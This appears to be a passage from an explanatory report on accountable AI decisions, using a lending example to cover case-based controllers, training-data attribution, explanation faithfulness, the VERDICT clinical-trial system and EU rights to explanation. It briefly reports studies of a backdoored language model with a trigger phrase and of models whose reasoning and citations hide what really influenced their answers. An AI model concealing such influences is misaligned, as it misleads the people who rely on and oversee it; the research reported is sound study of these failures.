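1. It trains a neural network on the 10,000 past loans to predict each loan's profit from the borrower's facts and the amount. The network's last step is a weighted sum of a short list of numbers. Those numbers become the loan's coordinates, so every past loan is a point in a space where predicted profit rises or falls at a constant rate in any direction.
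2. It picks candidate decisions at random, such as 100 different amounts for this applicant, and finds the coordinates of each.
3. For each candidate, it looks for the smallest group of past loans that surrounds it. In a space with *d* dimensions, *d* + 1 loans are enough.
4. It gives these loans weights that add up to 1, so that their weighted average lands on the candidate or as close to it as possible. Any distance that remains is the residual.
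5. It discards the candidates with large residuals, because past cases support them poorly.
6. It estimates the profit of each remaining candidate as the weighted average of its supporting cases' profits, and chooses the highest.

With *b* for the candidate's position, and *b_c*, *v_c* and *w_c* for the position, recorded value and weight of each supporting case, the residual and the estimated value are

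*r* = min ‖*b* − Σ *w_c b_c*‖ and *v̂* = Σ *w_c v_c*

No weight may be negative. If the smallest group surrounds the candidate, only one set of weights reproduces the candidate, so the lender cannot shift weight towards a convenient case. Finding the smallest group among thousands of loans would take too long, so the program searches only the candidate's nearest neighbours. Sun and colleagues report that this search takes less than 10 seconds for 100 candidates.

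### A small loan and a large one

Suppose the space has two dimensions, and the relevant past loans are at (0,0), (4,0) and (0,4). They earned the lender 10, 2 and 6, in hundreds of euros. The network's last step fits all three with the rule

profit = 10 − 2*x* − *y*

The applicant asked for €20,000, which puts her at (3,3). A loan of €5,000 would put her at (1,1).

The small loan is inside the triangle formed by the past cases. Weights of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 reproduce its position exactly, so its residual is 0. Its estimated value is 0.5 × 10 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.25 × 6 = 7, or €700.

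The large loan, at (3,3), is outside the triangle. The nearest supported point is (2,2), halfway between the loans that earned 2 and 6, so the past cases give that point a value of 4. The residual is the distance between the two points, which is √2, or about 1.41.

| Candidate | Position | Nearest supported point | Residual | Value from past cases | Value from the network's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
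| €5,000 | (1,1) | (1,1) | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| €20,000 | (3,3) | (2,2) | 1.41 | 4 | 1 |

For the large loan, the two values differ by 3. Sun and colleagues prove a limit on this difference. If *l* is the network's last step and *b̂* is the nearest supported point, then

|*l*(*b̂*) − *l*(*b*)| ≤ ‖*l*‖ × *r*

Here ‖*l*‖ is the steepness of the rule, √(2² + 1²), or about 2.24. Multiplying it by the residual gives 3.16, and the actual difference of 3 is below this limit. If the lender accepts only residuals of up to 1, it discards the large loan and offers €5,000.

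Both values in the bound come from the same network, and neither is the profit the loan would actually bring, so the lender can be wrong about the applicant by more than the bound. If she took the €5,000 and repaid nothing, the estimate of €700 would be wrong by thousands of euros even though the bound is 0. The weighted average also does not show how much the outcomes vary. The estimate of 7 combines loans that earned 10, 2 and 6, and Sun and colleagues warn users to be careful when similar cases ended very differently.

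### The pendulum, the maze and the hospital

Sun and colleagues first tested the controller on a simulated pendulum, which it had to swing upright and hold there. They combined data from two versions of the pendulum, one with its motor reversed, so the controller had to work out from recent movements which one it was controlling. Scores closer to zero are better.

| Method | 100,000 recorded steps | 300,000 steps | 600,000 steps |
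|---|---|---|---|
| Accountable Offline Controller | −1.39 | −1.25 | −0.60 |
| Planning with a learned simulator | −1.50 | −1.34 | −1.41 |
| Learning the value of each action | −4.10 | −11.95 | −15.27 |
| Imitating the log | −422.77 | −225.32 | −126.74 |
| Copying the single nearest case | −557.07 | −690.49 | −512.71 |
| Using several nearest cases | −849.45 | −670.51 | −645.72 |

The controller did about as well as the best black-box method, and its small lead with 100,000 steps is well within the variation between runs. It did far better than the nearest-neighbour methods, which can also cite past cases. The experiment therefore shows that citing cases need not make decisions worse if the program chooses and combines them well.

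The controller needed the filter on residuals to score well. It scored −1.25 when it kept the half of its candidates with the smallest residuals, −503.39 when it kept 90%, and −853.29 with no filter. The large loan shows how this can happen, since its value is 4 based on the past cases but only 1 based on the network. A program that ignored the residual could choose a candidate because its borrowed value was too high.

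The number of cases also affected the controller's score, which was −510.39 with 10 past cases per mixture and −1.25 with 20. A loan applicant might want to see three or four comparable loans, but a system like this may need more cases than a person can easily read.

In the maze experiment, four expert programs had each recorded 250 routes, but none of the routes ran from the start to the goal. The controller joined parts of these routes, and the researchers could see which experts' routes it was using at each step. It began with a mixture of routes from two experts that had set out from the same place. After passing one of the two gates in the middle, it used routes from an expert that had continued from there.

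The hospital data came from more than 6,000 patients on the general ward of a Californian medical centre. The log held 8 fixed facts about each patient and 35 measurements that changed over time, and the decision was whether to use an oxygen therapy device. Because the log did not include a measure of success, Sun and colleagues used a version of the controller that imitates doctors by averaging their past decisions. It matched the doctors' choices about as often as an ordinary neural network did. The result is useful to anyone who wants to replace a black box, but it does not show whether the patients recovered.

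A doctor could also use the supporting cases to recognise an unusual patient. For some borderline patients, the surrounding group included both people who had received the device and people who had not, while the patient's nearest neighbours had all received the same treatment. The evidence for this use is a set of plotted examples, so it is unclear how often it would help.

All these tasks involved simple choices. On a simulated walking robot with four joints to control at once, random candidate actions were almost never good enough, and the controller scored −90.44. When an imitation model proposed the candidates, the controller scored 276.98, compared with 208.72 for the imitation model alone. But the past cases then support only the choice among the proposals, which themselves come from a black box.

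### Resembling, influencing and justifying

People can mean several things when they say a past case is "behind" a decision, and a case that resembles the applicant's may not have influenced her score. Suppose a borrower named Tom had almost the same income, debts and job as the applicant, and did not repay. If the vendor retrained the model without Tom's loan, her score would still be 0.58, because the model learned the same pattern from hundreds of similar loans.

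Vera, a shipowner, had huge debts and defaulted. Without her loan, the model would penalise debt less and the applicant would score 0.60. Vera's case influenced the score even though she and the applicant have almost nothing in common. Neither case justifies the refusal unless a rule allows the lender to refuse one person because another defaulted.

The Accountable Offline Controller cites cases that resemble the candidate in its learned space and uses their outcomes to calculate the candidate's value. But every loan in the log influenced the network that defines that space, and the weights on the cited cases do not measure this influence.

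Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, show how much resemblance and influence can differ. They trained an image classifier on pictures, 20% of which had wrong labels, then tried to find the labels that had harmed it. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1, ranking the pictures by resemblance scored 0.53, while the best method that took the training process into account scored 0.76.

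In another test, researchers trained a language model to give a wrong answer when a trigger phrase appeared in a certain context. Some harmless training examples contained the same phrase in other contexts. A search by resemblance wrongly selected 21.2% of these harmless examples, about twice as many as a random search, and would have led an investigator to blame many of them for the wrong answers. The best influence method selected 0.1%. After the researchers removed the examples that this method ranked highest and retrained the model, the trigger worked about 5% of the time, down from 80.9%.

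A document can also resemble an answer without supporting it. *DataDignity*, by Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier, tests for this with 3,537 invented encyclopaedia articles, including versions that cover the same topic but leave out the answer. Language models' explanations of their own answers also present information that merely agrees with an answer as information the answer depended on. In 48 of 50 false attributions examined in *Did the Model Use That?* (2026), the model would have given the same answer without that information.

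### Measuring influence

Training-data attribution is the study of how individual training examples affect a model. The usual definition of influence compares two models. If *D* is the full set of loans and *z* is Vera's, her influence on the applicant's score is

score from a model trained on *D* without *z* − score from a model trained on *D*

which is 0.60 − 0.58 = 0.02. The direct way to find it is to retrain the model without Vera's loan. If one training run takes ten seconds, the vendor could leave out each of the 10,000 loans in turn in about 28 hours. For a large language model, a single run can take months.

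One training run per loan might not be enough, because chance events in training, such as the order of the loans, also change the model. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues found in *Distributional Training Data Attribution* that this noise almost hides the effect of removing one example, though averaging a very large number of runs can recover it. The experiments in *LoRIF* (2026) needed 2,550 training runs to measure the influence of 50 examples. Scores from a single run are unreliable for the same reason, and *f-INE* (2025) shows that they change with the random starting point.

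Most researchers therefore estimate a training example's influence without retraining the model. Many have used influence functions, which Koh and Liang revived for machine learning in 2017. These calculate how the model would change if one example were given very slightly more weight. Other methods follow the training run step by step and estimate how a change at one step would affect the final model.

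The accuracy of these estimates varies widely. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared step-by-step estimates with the results of leaving an example out of a training step. The measure of agreement was rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings match and about 0 when they are unrelated. A common method assumes a simpler training algorithm than most developers now use. Correcting this raised the correlation for GPT-2 from 0.48 to 0.84 in the best setting. For a small image model that learned in large steps, the correlation rose only from 0.015 to 0.09, so even the corrected ranking was of little use.

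Attribution is especially difficult for large language models. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, found that influence functions performed poorly in most settings. *DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark for attribution methods, found that no method was best at every task and that simpler techniques were sometimes competitive. Newer methods improve on the early ones. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, present a near-optimal way to estimate the effect of adding or removing data. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, trace behaviour to general concepts instead of single test examples. Simple versions of their approach are more than 20 times faster than standard influence functions but perform worse when the data changes substantially.

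Some disagreement will remain even with better estimates, because people can ask different questions about influence. The applicant might want to know which loans lowered her score, or which loans made the model worse at predicting people like her. An investigator might measure a loan's effect by removing it or by making it count for less. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* shows that such choices can change the ranking of loans even when researchers calculate every effect exactly. An auditor should therefore state the question before naming the most influential loans, and a lender should not be free to pick the question afterwards.

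Attribution is much more reliable for simple systems. In *D'BEAST*, Irfan, Khatim and Arief (2026) trained a simulated car that looks up the value of each action in a table. They logged every change to the table, so they could replay the training exactly while leaving out chosen events. They examined 47 decisions in which the trained car acted differently from a version that went on to fail. In 46 of them, removing or altering a small group of bad experiences (median size one) made the trained car choose the failing action. Removing the same number of other bad experiences, chosen at random, never changed the decision.

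In one case, the car braked and steered left because it had once driven straight on from the same position and left the road. When the researchers removed that event, the car preferred to go straight. When they kept the event and removed only its penalty, the car still narrowly preferred to brake. This let them separate the effect of the event from the effect of the penalty, which few attribution methods can do.

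The replay keeps the rest of the log fixed, though a car without that accident would have driven differently afterwards and had other experiences. The method also requires a table small enough to replay exactly. A lender with a simple points table could use the same approach, which is a good reason to prefer such a table when a more complex model is only slightly more accurate.

### What a precedent can justify

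Lawyers also argue from past cases. *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI* (2025) describes how they cite cases that ended the way they want and contrast them with similar cases that ended differently, on the principle that like cases deserve like treatment. A lender that followed this practice would show the applicant similar borrowers who repaid as well as those who defaulted, and explain how she differed from those who repaid.

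The principle of treating similar cases alike does not specify which similarities count. Two borrowers might be alike in income, age and birthplace, but the law may allow the lender to consider only income. *A decision-support system applied to Law* (2026) describes a system that avoids precedents and presents the enacted rules that led to its conclusion. A lender needs both past cases and rules, because past loans can give it grounds to refuse a loan but not the legal right to do so.

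### Precedents from a biased lender

Suppose the lender's credit officers spent years demanding higher incomes from people born abroad, and the lender now trains the imitating version of the controller on their decisions. When the controller refuses an applicant born abroad, it can retrieve five similar people whom the officers also refused. These real cases give the refusal a clear supportive basis, so the decision is accountable by the definition of Sun and colleagues, although the precedents only show that the lender has discriminated before.

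Training a system on outcomes instead of past decisions helps. *CoupVisor* (2026), a study of a program that advises players of a bluffing game, found that a system trained to match a log of successful and unsuccessful players learns to imitate the average player. Rewarding the final result taught it to imitate the successful ones. A lender could similarly train a system on who repaid rather than on what its officers decided. But it has outcomes only for the people it accepted, and foreign-born borrowers who were charged higher interest may have defaulted because of the higher rate.

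The lender could also change which cases the controller may use. In the maze, Sun and colleagues copied the routes of an expert who used the upper gate until they appeared four times as often in the collection, and the controller went through that gate in 76 of 100 runs. When they kept only a quarter of those routes, the number fell to 17. A lender could likewise remove tainted decisions. A dishonest lender could add copies of convenient cases, so an auditor should check how the lender assembled its collection as well as the cases it cites. Changing the collection does not retrain the network that sets the coordinates, so the network may still carry the old bias.

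A more thorough repair is to try to remove what the model learned from the bad cases. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback to Improve Alignment*, applied weighted mixtures to language models. Developers often train these models to score well with a second model, called a reward model, which is trained on people's choices between pairs of answers. When a language model gave a bad answer, Liu and colleagues looked for the human choices whose mixture best matched it in the reward model's learned space. They then partly reversed the training on those choices and adjusted the language model.

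On the prompts that had produced bad answers, the repaired models beat the originals in 69% to 81% of comparisons. Liu and colleagues take this as evidence that they had found the training data responsible for the bad answers. But the repair also involved further training on those same prompts, which might have improved the answers anyway. A lender using this method should retrain at least once without the suspected cases to see whether they mattered.

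Supporting cases can make bias easier to find. An auditor who collected the supporting cases for 1,000 refusals might notice that foreign-born applicants were almost always compared with people refused by the same two officers. An individual applicant would probably not notice this, because she has only the few cases used in her own decision.

### When similarity is learned too

The controller measures similarity with coordinates from its own network, so the network that produces a decision also determines which past cases support it. If the network has learned to treat an applicant's postcode as a sign of risk, it will place people from that postcode close together, and her supporting cases will be neighbours who defaulted. These cases will look to the lender like independent confirmation of the score, but they reflect the same assumption about her postcode.

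Explanations by example are generally sensitive to the quality of the learned space used to compare cases. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) lists this as a limitation, even though pathologists find comparison with familiar cases natural. Abandoning learned similarity is not an easy solution, since the nearest-neighbour methods did badly on the pendulum.

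People can check the comparisons instead. *Machine Learning for Medicine Must Be Interpretable, Shareable, Reproducible and Accountable* (2025) recommends using real patients as the examples, so that a doctor can open their records. A credit officer could object that the five cited borrowers were all students, while the applicant is a nurse. The lender could also ask officers to judge whether pairs of borrowers are alike before seeing the network's output, then measure how often their judgments match it. This would expose strange comparisons, but not a bias that the officers share with the network.

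Showing the cases to the applicant is harder because they contain other people's financial information. If the lender removes enough detail to protect those borrowers, the applicant may no longer be able to tell whether they were like her.

### The first applicant of her kind

Suppose the applicant works in a trade that did not exist when the vendor collected its 10,000 loans. If she lies far outside the past cases, her residual will be large, and the lender can see that it has little evidence about her. Sun and colleagues tested this kind of warning on the walking robot. After 500 steps they began to disturb its movements at random, and the residual rose sharply just as the robot's performance dropped.

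The warning is useful only if the system can decline to decide. In Sun and colleagues' experiments, the controller kept a fixed share of its candidates, such as the best-supported half, instead of applying a fixed limit on the residual. Some candidates therefore always passed, even if all of them were far from any past case. This is reasonable for a pendulum controller, which has to act at every moment, but a lender can refer an unusual application to a person and should use a fixed limit. A clinical interface described in *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (2026) uses a similar limit. It shows how often similar patients received a treatment plan, and gives no recommendation if fewer than 10 out of 100 did.

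A small residual does not guarantee that the records contain a similar case. The €5,000 loan at (1,1) has a residual of 0, but the nearest past loan is 1.41 away. If the past loans were a hundred times further apart, a loan in the middle would still have a residual of 0, although none of the past loans would be similar to it. The lender should therefore also report the distance to the nearest past loan.

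Yao, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Offline RL with Smooth OOD Generalization in Convex Hull and its Neighborhood*, argue that many programs are held too strictly to their data and so underestimate good options. Their method lets a program go slightly beyond the region surrounded by past cases, and estimates the value of an unfamiliar action from a recorded one nearby. Within that wider region they can limit how much the network's values differ from those at recorded cases, but further out the possible difference keeps growing with distance. The method outperformed earlier ones on a standard set of simulated control tasks. The guarantee assumes an idealised kind of neural network and, like the bound for the controller, limits differences between the network's own values.

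If the lender refuses everyone in the new trade because it has no past cases like theirs, it will never get any. Sun and colleagues suggest that future versions could deliberately explore uncertain options, and a lender could do this by making small loans to some of these applicants and recording the results. Until it has those results, it should tell the applicants it refuses that it lacks evidence about people in their trade, not that they are a bad risk.

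## Stated reasons that can be tested against the decision

When a lender refuses an applicant and says it lacks evidence about people in her trade, she cannot tell whether that is the real reason. The lender might send the same sentence to everyone it refuses. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to test a stated reason against the decision it is supposed to explain.

### Explanations, statistics and proofs

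*Accountability of AI Under the Law* (Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues, 2017) treats explanation as one of three tools for holding AI systems to account, along with theoretical guarantees and statistical evidence.

A theoretical guarantee is a proof about how a system behaves, such as the proof that a lender applied its sealed rule. It covers the applicant's case, but only for properties that can be defined exactly, and nobody has an exact definition of a wrongful refusal. Statistical evidence covers many decisions and might show that the lender approves more men than women with the same finances. Some discrimination is visible only in such totals, but they cannot show whether a particular woman would have got the loan if she had been a man. An explanation concerns one decision and is most useful where, as in lending, nobody could fully specify the problem in advance and the inputs may be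 wrong.

Doshi-Velez and colleagues want an explanation to be understandable and to answer at least one of three questions. Someone refused a loan, for example, might ask what the main factors were, whether changing one of them would have changed the outcome, or why a neighbour with much the same income and debts got a loan.

A lender can test whether a factor affected a refusal without revealing its model's parameters, by changing that entry in the applicant's file, running the model again and comparing the results. If changing only the applicant's recorded race turned the refusal into an approval, a court could conclude that race mattered without knowing anything else about the model. The test requires the lender to have kept the file and the model version, and the factor has to be in the data. For example, no one can test whether a model uses a stand-in for age if the applicants' ages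 were never recorded.

Explanations also take time and money, and a lender that has to explain every score might choose a simpler model that makes more mistakes. Doshi-Velez and colleagues think society generally demands an explanation when a decision affects someone other than the decision-maker, when finding a mistake would be useful, and when there is reason to suspect one. An applicant whose file still lists a debt she repaid in January meets all three conditions.

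### Faithful reasons and plausible ones

A reason is faithful if it produced the decision, and plausible if people find it convincing. Suppose the lender tells the applicant she was refused because of her short time in her job. Most credit officers would find that plausible. But if the model still gives her 0.58 when the lender enters ten years in the job instead of one, the reason is unfaithful. A model might also mark down applications that arrive after midnight. Few people would guess this, but it would be the faithful explanation for some refusals.

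Doshi-Velez and colleagues point out that people, too, often give wrong reasons for their decisions. A machine's explanation can be tested by running the machine again with different inputs. Doshi-Velez and colleagues call an explanation counterfactually faithful if the decision then changes in the way the explanation implies. For example, an applicant who is told she was refused a loan because of her income can expect approval once it rises, provided the rest of her situation is similar. A regulator could measure how often a lender's explanations pass this test and set a minimum.

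### The pivotal flip rate

*Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) makes this expectation part of its definition of accountability. An accountable decision-maker returns four things:

DECIDE(*y*, *x*, Π) = (*d*, γ, ρ, δ)

Here *y* is the set of requirements, *x* is the case, and Π is a set of policies for filling in missing information. The output consists of the decision *d*, its derivation γ, the assumptions ρ and the pivotal conditions δ. The assumptions are values the decision relies on but neither the file nor the policies establish. The pivotal conditions are the facts that would reverse the decision if they changed.

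For the refused applicant, the derivation is the calculation of 0.58 from her file and the comparison with 0.62. An assumption might be that her job is permanent, if her file does not mention it and the lender has no policy on it. The pivotal conditions are what would have to be different for her to get the loan. The definition covers what an account contains but not who is entitled to receive it.

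The pivotal flip rate measures whether the stated pivotal conditions are faithful. A tester changes them in each of *n* cases, runs the system again and counts the reversals. If *dⱼ* is the original decision in case *j* and *d′ⱼ* is the new one, then

pivotal flip rate = (number of cases in which *d′ⱼ* ≠ *dⱼ*) / *n*

Suppose the lender tells the applicant that the debt listed by the credit bureau was the pivotal condition. When the lender deletes the debt and reruns the March model, her score rises from 0.58 to 0.60, which is still a refusal, so the stated condition fails the test. If the lender had named both the debt and her credit card balance, and clearing both gave her 0.63, the explanation would have passed. If the lender repeats the test on 200 refusals and 130 become approvals, its pivotal flip rate is 65%.

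A stated reason that fails the test may still have affected the decision. The debt lowered her score by 0.02, but removing it was not enough to reverse the refusal. An explanation can also pass the test without being useful. A lender could tell every refused applicant that they would have got the loan with three times the income and no debts. Those changes would reverse almost every refusal, but applicants would learn very little from the explanation. A tester should therefore also check whether a smaller change would have been enough.

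### How VERDICT reaches a decision

The same paper presents VERDICT, a system that decides whether a patient qualifies for a clinical trial. Language models read the documents, and a separate program makes the decision:

1. A language model breaks the trial's entry requirements into the smallest conditions that someone could check, and joins them in a logical formula φ. Each condition keeps a link to the text it came from.
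2. A language model looks up each condition in the patient's record. It marks the value as observed if the record settles it, imputed if a policy supplies a default, and unresolved otherwise. The observed and imputed values together form the patient's facts, *S*.
3. An SMT solver, a program that works out whether a set of logical and numerical statements can all be true together, tests φ and *S*. The patient is eligible if they are compatible.
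4. If they are not, a related solver finds the smallest number of facts in *S* that would have to change to make them compatible. These are the pivotal conditions. For an eligible patient, it finds the fewest changes that would rule the patient out.
5. A language model writes up the results for a clinician.

Suppose a trial admits adults with stage IV cancer who do not take blood thinners and are not allergic to a certain dye. A 54-year-old patient has stage III cancer, and his record mentions neither blood thinners nor allergies. The hospital's policy is to assume that patients do not take drugs their records do not mention, so VERDICT imputes that he takes no blood thinners. No policy covers allergies, so that condition stays unresolved, and the solver may choose whichever value would make him eligible. It still finds him ineligible because the trial requires stage IV cancer. His cancer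 stage is the pivotal condition, and the unresolved allergy condition appears as an assumption for a doctor to confirm.

The solver counts every changed fact as one change, however large. If a lender used the same method, earning €1 more and earning twice as much would each count as one change. The smallest set of changes is therefore not always the easiest to make, and some changes, such as being a different age, are impossible.

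A solver gives the same answer whenever it receives the same formula and facts, which language models do not reliably do. Two matching systems that rely on language models received both the policies for missing information and the results of applying them to each condition. Their final decisions still followed the policies in only 71% to 81% of cases.

### Accuracy and its failures

The researchers tested VERDICT on 552 patient–trial pairs from a 2016 benchmark called SIGIR and 363 from the TREC 2021 benchmark. They compared it with five other systems. A language model makes the decision in four of them: LLMMatch and CoT LLM, which the researchers wrote, and TrialGPT and ZSPM, which came from earlier work. The fifth, DLSC, passes the problem to a solver, as VERDICT does. The table gives F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is high only if a system finds most of the eligible patients and wrongly accepts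 few others.

| Benchmark | Language model used | VERDICT | Best other system |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIGIR, 552 pairs | GPT-4.1 | 0.900 | 0.884 (LLMMatch) |
| SIGIR, 552 pairs | GPT-4o | 0.836 | 0.806 (ZSPM) |
| SIGIR, 552 pairs | GPT-4o-mini | 0.754 | 0.691 (ZSPM) |
| TREC, 363 pairs | GPT-5-mini | 0.828 | 0.776 (LLMMatch) |
| TREC, 363 pairs | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.800 | 0.704 (CoT LLM) |
| TREC, 363 pairs | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.738 | 0.663 (CoT LLM) |

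Translating the problem into logic did not make the decisions worse. But a solver alone is not enough, since DLSC scored only 0.700, 0.700 and 0.470 on TREC. The researchers credit VERDICT's lead partly to the fact that it explicitly handles missing information.

The lead with GPT-4.1 is small, and the SIGIR labels are uncertain. They came from a majority vote across GPT-5's answers to five differently worded prompts. A clinician who checked 32 of them at first disagreed with 15. After reading GPT-5's reasoning, the clinician called ten of those cases ambiguous, changed four verdicts to match GPT-5's and kept one. Both benchmarks also use invented patients, whose records are much tidier than those of real patients.

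The researchers traced the cause of all 59 TREC cases in which VERDICT, using GPT-5-mini, disagreed with the official judgment. In 31 of them, VERDICT had filled a gap in the patient's record differently from the judges. In 14, the judges had applied a broader standard of relevance than strict eligibility. In ten, the language model had misread the requirements. Three cases depended on requirements that cannot be checked against a patient's record, and in one the trial's text was incomplete.

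Most of the disagreements thus came from the policy for handling missing information. VERDICT makes that policy visible, but a person still has to choose it, because no solver can. A hospital that treats every unmentioned test as failed, for example, will turn away patients with sparse records, who may have had less regular care or speak a different language from their doctors.

### Do the stated reasons hold up?

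To measure flip rates, the researchers took cases in which a system had rejected a patient. One language model rewrote the patient's record so that the stated reasons no longer applied, and another checked the rewrite. The system then decided again. All the systems used GPT-4.1 except one version of CoT LLM, which used GPT-5.

| System | Pivotal flip rate |
|---|---|
| VERDICT | 84.3% |
| CoT LLM with GPT-4.1 | 65.0% |
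| TrialGPT | 61.1% |
| CoT LLM with GPT-5 | 59.5% |
| LLMMatch, asked to list the necessary changes | 57.7% |
| LLMMatch | 48.9% |
| ZSPM | 26.6% |

A doctor who removed every obstacle LLMMatch listed would therefore still have faced a rejection about half the time. Explicitly asking LLMMatch what would have to change helped only a little.

VERDICT's rate is 100% by construction, but only for the formal version of a case. If the solver calculates that changing certain facts in *S* would reverse the decision, changing them does reverse it. The 84.3% figure is lower because the test changed the written record, which a language model then had to read again.

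A clinician who checked a sample of the rewritten records approved only 7 of the 15 for VERDICT, compared with 86 of 103 for the other systems. The rest were medically incoherent, failed to remove the stated obstacle or added a new one. After adjusting for this, VERDICT's flip rate is 80.9% (95% confidence interval 56.0% to 95.0%) and the best rival's is 72.7% (65.0% to 82.3%). VERDICT is probably ahead, but the margin is uncertain. The researchers tested only rejections, so they did not check VERDICT's stated reasons for accepting patients.

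The guarantee does not cover the language model's extraction of facts from the original text. In at least 4 of the 40 trials the researchers audited, the model had turned a range such as "aged 18 to 65" into "at least 18". VERDICT could then accept a 70-year-old through a logically valid derivation. The researchers warn that a formal proof may lead readers to check the extracted facts less carefully.

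The clinician also compared explanations without knowing which system produced them. The clinician preferred VERDICT's explanation to ZSPM's in 13 of 16 cases and rated the other three as ties. In the comparison with LLMMatch, the clinician preferred VERDICT's explanation in 11 cases and LLMMatch's in three, with two ties. One person made all these judgments, and the clinicians who reviewed the work were co-authors of the paper. In four of the comparisons with ZSPM, only ZSPM's decision matched the reference label, yet the clinician preferred VERDICT's explanation in three of them and rated the fourth as a tie. An expert may therefore prefer the explanation for a decision that is probably wrong.

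### When language models explain themselves

Most language models have no solver to supply reasons for their decisions, so a lender that uses a language model to assess applications may ask the model itself what the applicant should have done differently.

*LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on this kind of question. For instance, the models used a person's age and education to predict whether that person earned more than $50,000. The researchers collected each model's prediction for every possible combination of facts, so they knew the smallest change that would reverse each prediction.

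When asked what would have to change to reverse a prediction, the models usually named changes that worked but were far larger than necessary. To get a house's predicted price above $1.5 million, OpenAI's o3 proposed the largest house in the data in 46% of cases. When asked for the smallest change that would work, the models usually proposed changes that were too small. On the income task, the average share of answers that reversed the prediction fell from 97% to 36%. A rejected applicant who followed such advice would probably be rejected again.

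At least among smaller models, success increases with size. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) asked ten models with between 1 billion and more than 70 billion parameters to edit texts, such as film reviews, so that the model would classify them differently. The share of edits that changed the classification rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. Mayne and colleagues found no clear link with general ability, but they included no very small models, and they compared the answers with the exact smallest change needed.

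Kalyvas and colleagues also had the models name the key evidence before editing. The edits then overlapped more with the passages that people had marked as important but reversed the classification less often, so the explanations were more plausible but less faithful. A lender that judged its explanations by asking customers whether they made sense could mistake plausible explanations for faithful ones.

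Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers can test that reasoning too. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, gave 12 models multiple-choice questions, then repeated them with a hint that pointed to a wrong answer, such as a professor's supposed opinion. In 10,276 cases, a model switched to the suggested answer. Depending on the model, its reasoning acknowledged the hint in 39.7% to 89.9% of these cases. When the hint was that the model had given the suggested answer before, the rate was only 35.5%.

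These figures depend heavily on the judging method. One automatic judge found acknowledgements in 69.7% of cases, and another method found them in 82.6%. For the professor's opinion, the two figures were 53.9% and 97.3%. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues reported rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Young's figure for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8%, perhaps because the hints were more explicit. The results are good evidence that models leave out real influences, but they don't show exactly how often.

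An applicant would normally see only the final answer, which is less informative than the reasoning. Using a rougher keyword count, Young found that about 87.5% of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint, compared with about 28.6% of the answers. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in 93% of its reasoning texts and in none of its answers. A lender that uses such a model should therefore keep the reasoning as well as the letter.

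A model's citations may also fail to show how it produced its answer. According to *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026), a citation is faithful only if the model used the cited document to construct its answer. A model may instead answer from its training and attach a document that happens to confirm the answer, in which case the citation is correct but unfaithful.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026) exposed this in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* by copying four words from a model's answer into a passage it had not cited. In one case, a model with 7 billion parameters correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about him. After the researchers pasted "Heath Ledger plays the" into the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon. Citations switched in this way for 9.1% to 14.8% of claims on three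 sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and for 2.9% on a set based on other web pages. Other developers had trained three search agents from the same model by rewarding correct answers, and these agents did about as badly. The study would probably have detected a difference of seven percentage points or more.

A citation that stays in place might still have had no influence on the answer, so this test can reveal some unfaithful citations but cannot show that the rest are faithful. *How Do LLMs Cite?* argues that researchers have to look inside the model to show this. Asking the model is no substitute. In *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026), Llama-3.1-70B was asked to name the document whose removal would most change its decision, and it was right on only 26% of 200 questions.

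### Rights to an explanation

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of certain automated decisions. The EU's Court of Justice interpreted this right in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because Dun & Bradstreet had assessed her credit standing automatically and rated it too low.

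The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data to produce the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because she could not easily understand them. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have led to a different result. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must submit it to the regulator or court, which then weighs the company's interests against hers.

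The ruling implies that an explanation must be faithful, since a letter that cites the wrong factor does not describe the principles the lender actually applied. The Court's suggestion is also close to a statement of pivotal conditions. But the Court did not prescribe a test, so the applicant may still have to persuade a regulator or court to make the lender run the model again.

This right covers decisions based solely on automated processing. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. A lender that does so may not avoid the right by replying that a credit officer confirmed the refusal.

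Article 86 of the AI Act also covers decisions that a human helps to make. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk systems, including those for credit assessment. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must then give that person a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. For credit decisions, this duty falls on the lender rather than the system's vendor. A lender might try to satisfy it by listing "income and existing debts", which would not tell the applicant what would have changed the outcome.

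It is unclear whether applicants can already rely on Article 86. The EU postponed the requirements for high-risk credit systems until December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those requirements, but it depends on the Act's definition of a high-risk system.

### When an explanation shifts the blame

Even a good explanation may lead people to blame the wrong party. *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* argues that explanations produced after a decision can shift blame away from a system's designers.

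Blame depends partly on a person's reasons for acting. If a system gives reasons for a refusal, people may see it as an agent that acted on them and blame it instead of the company that built it.

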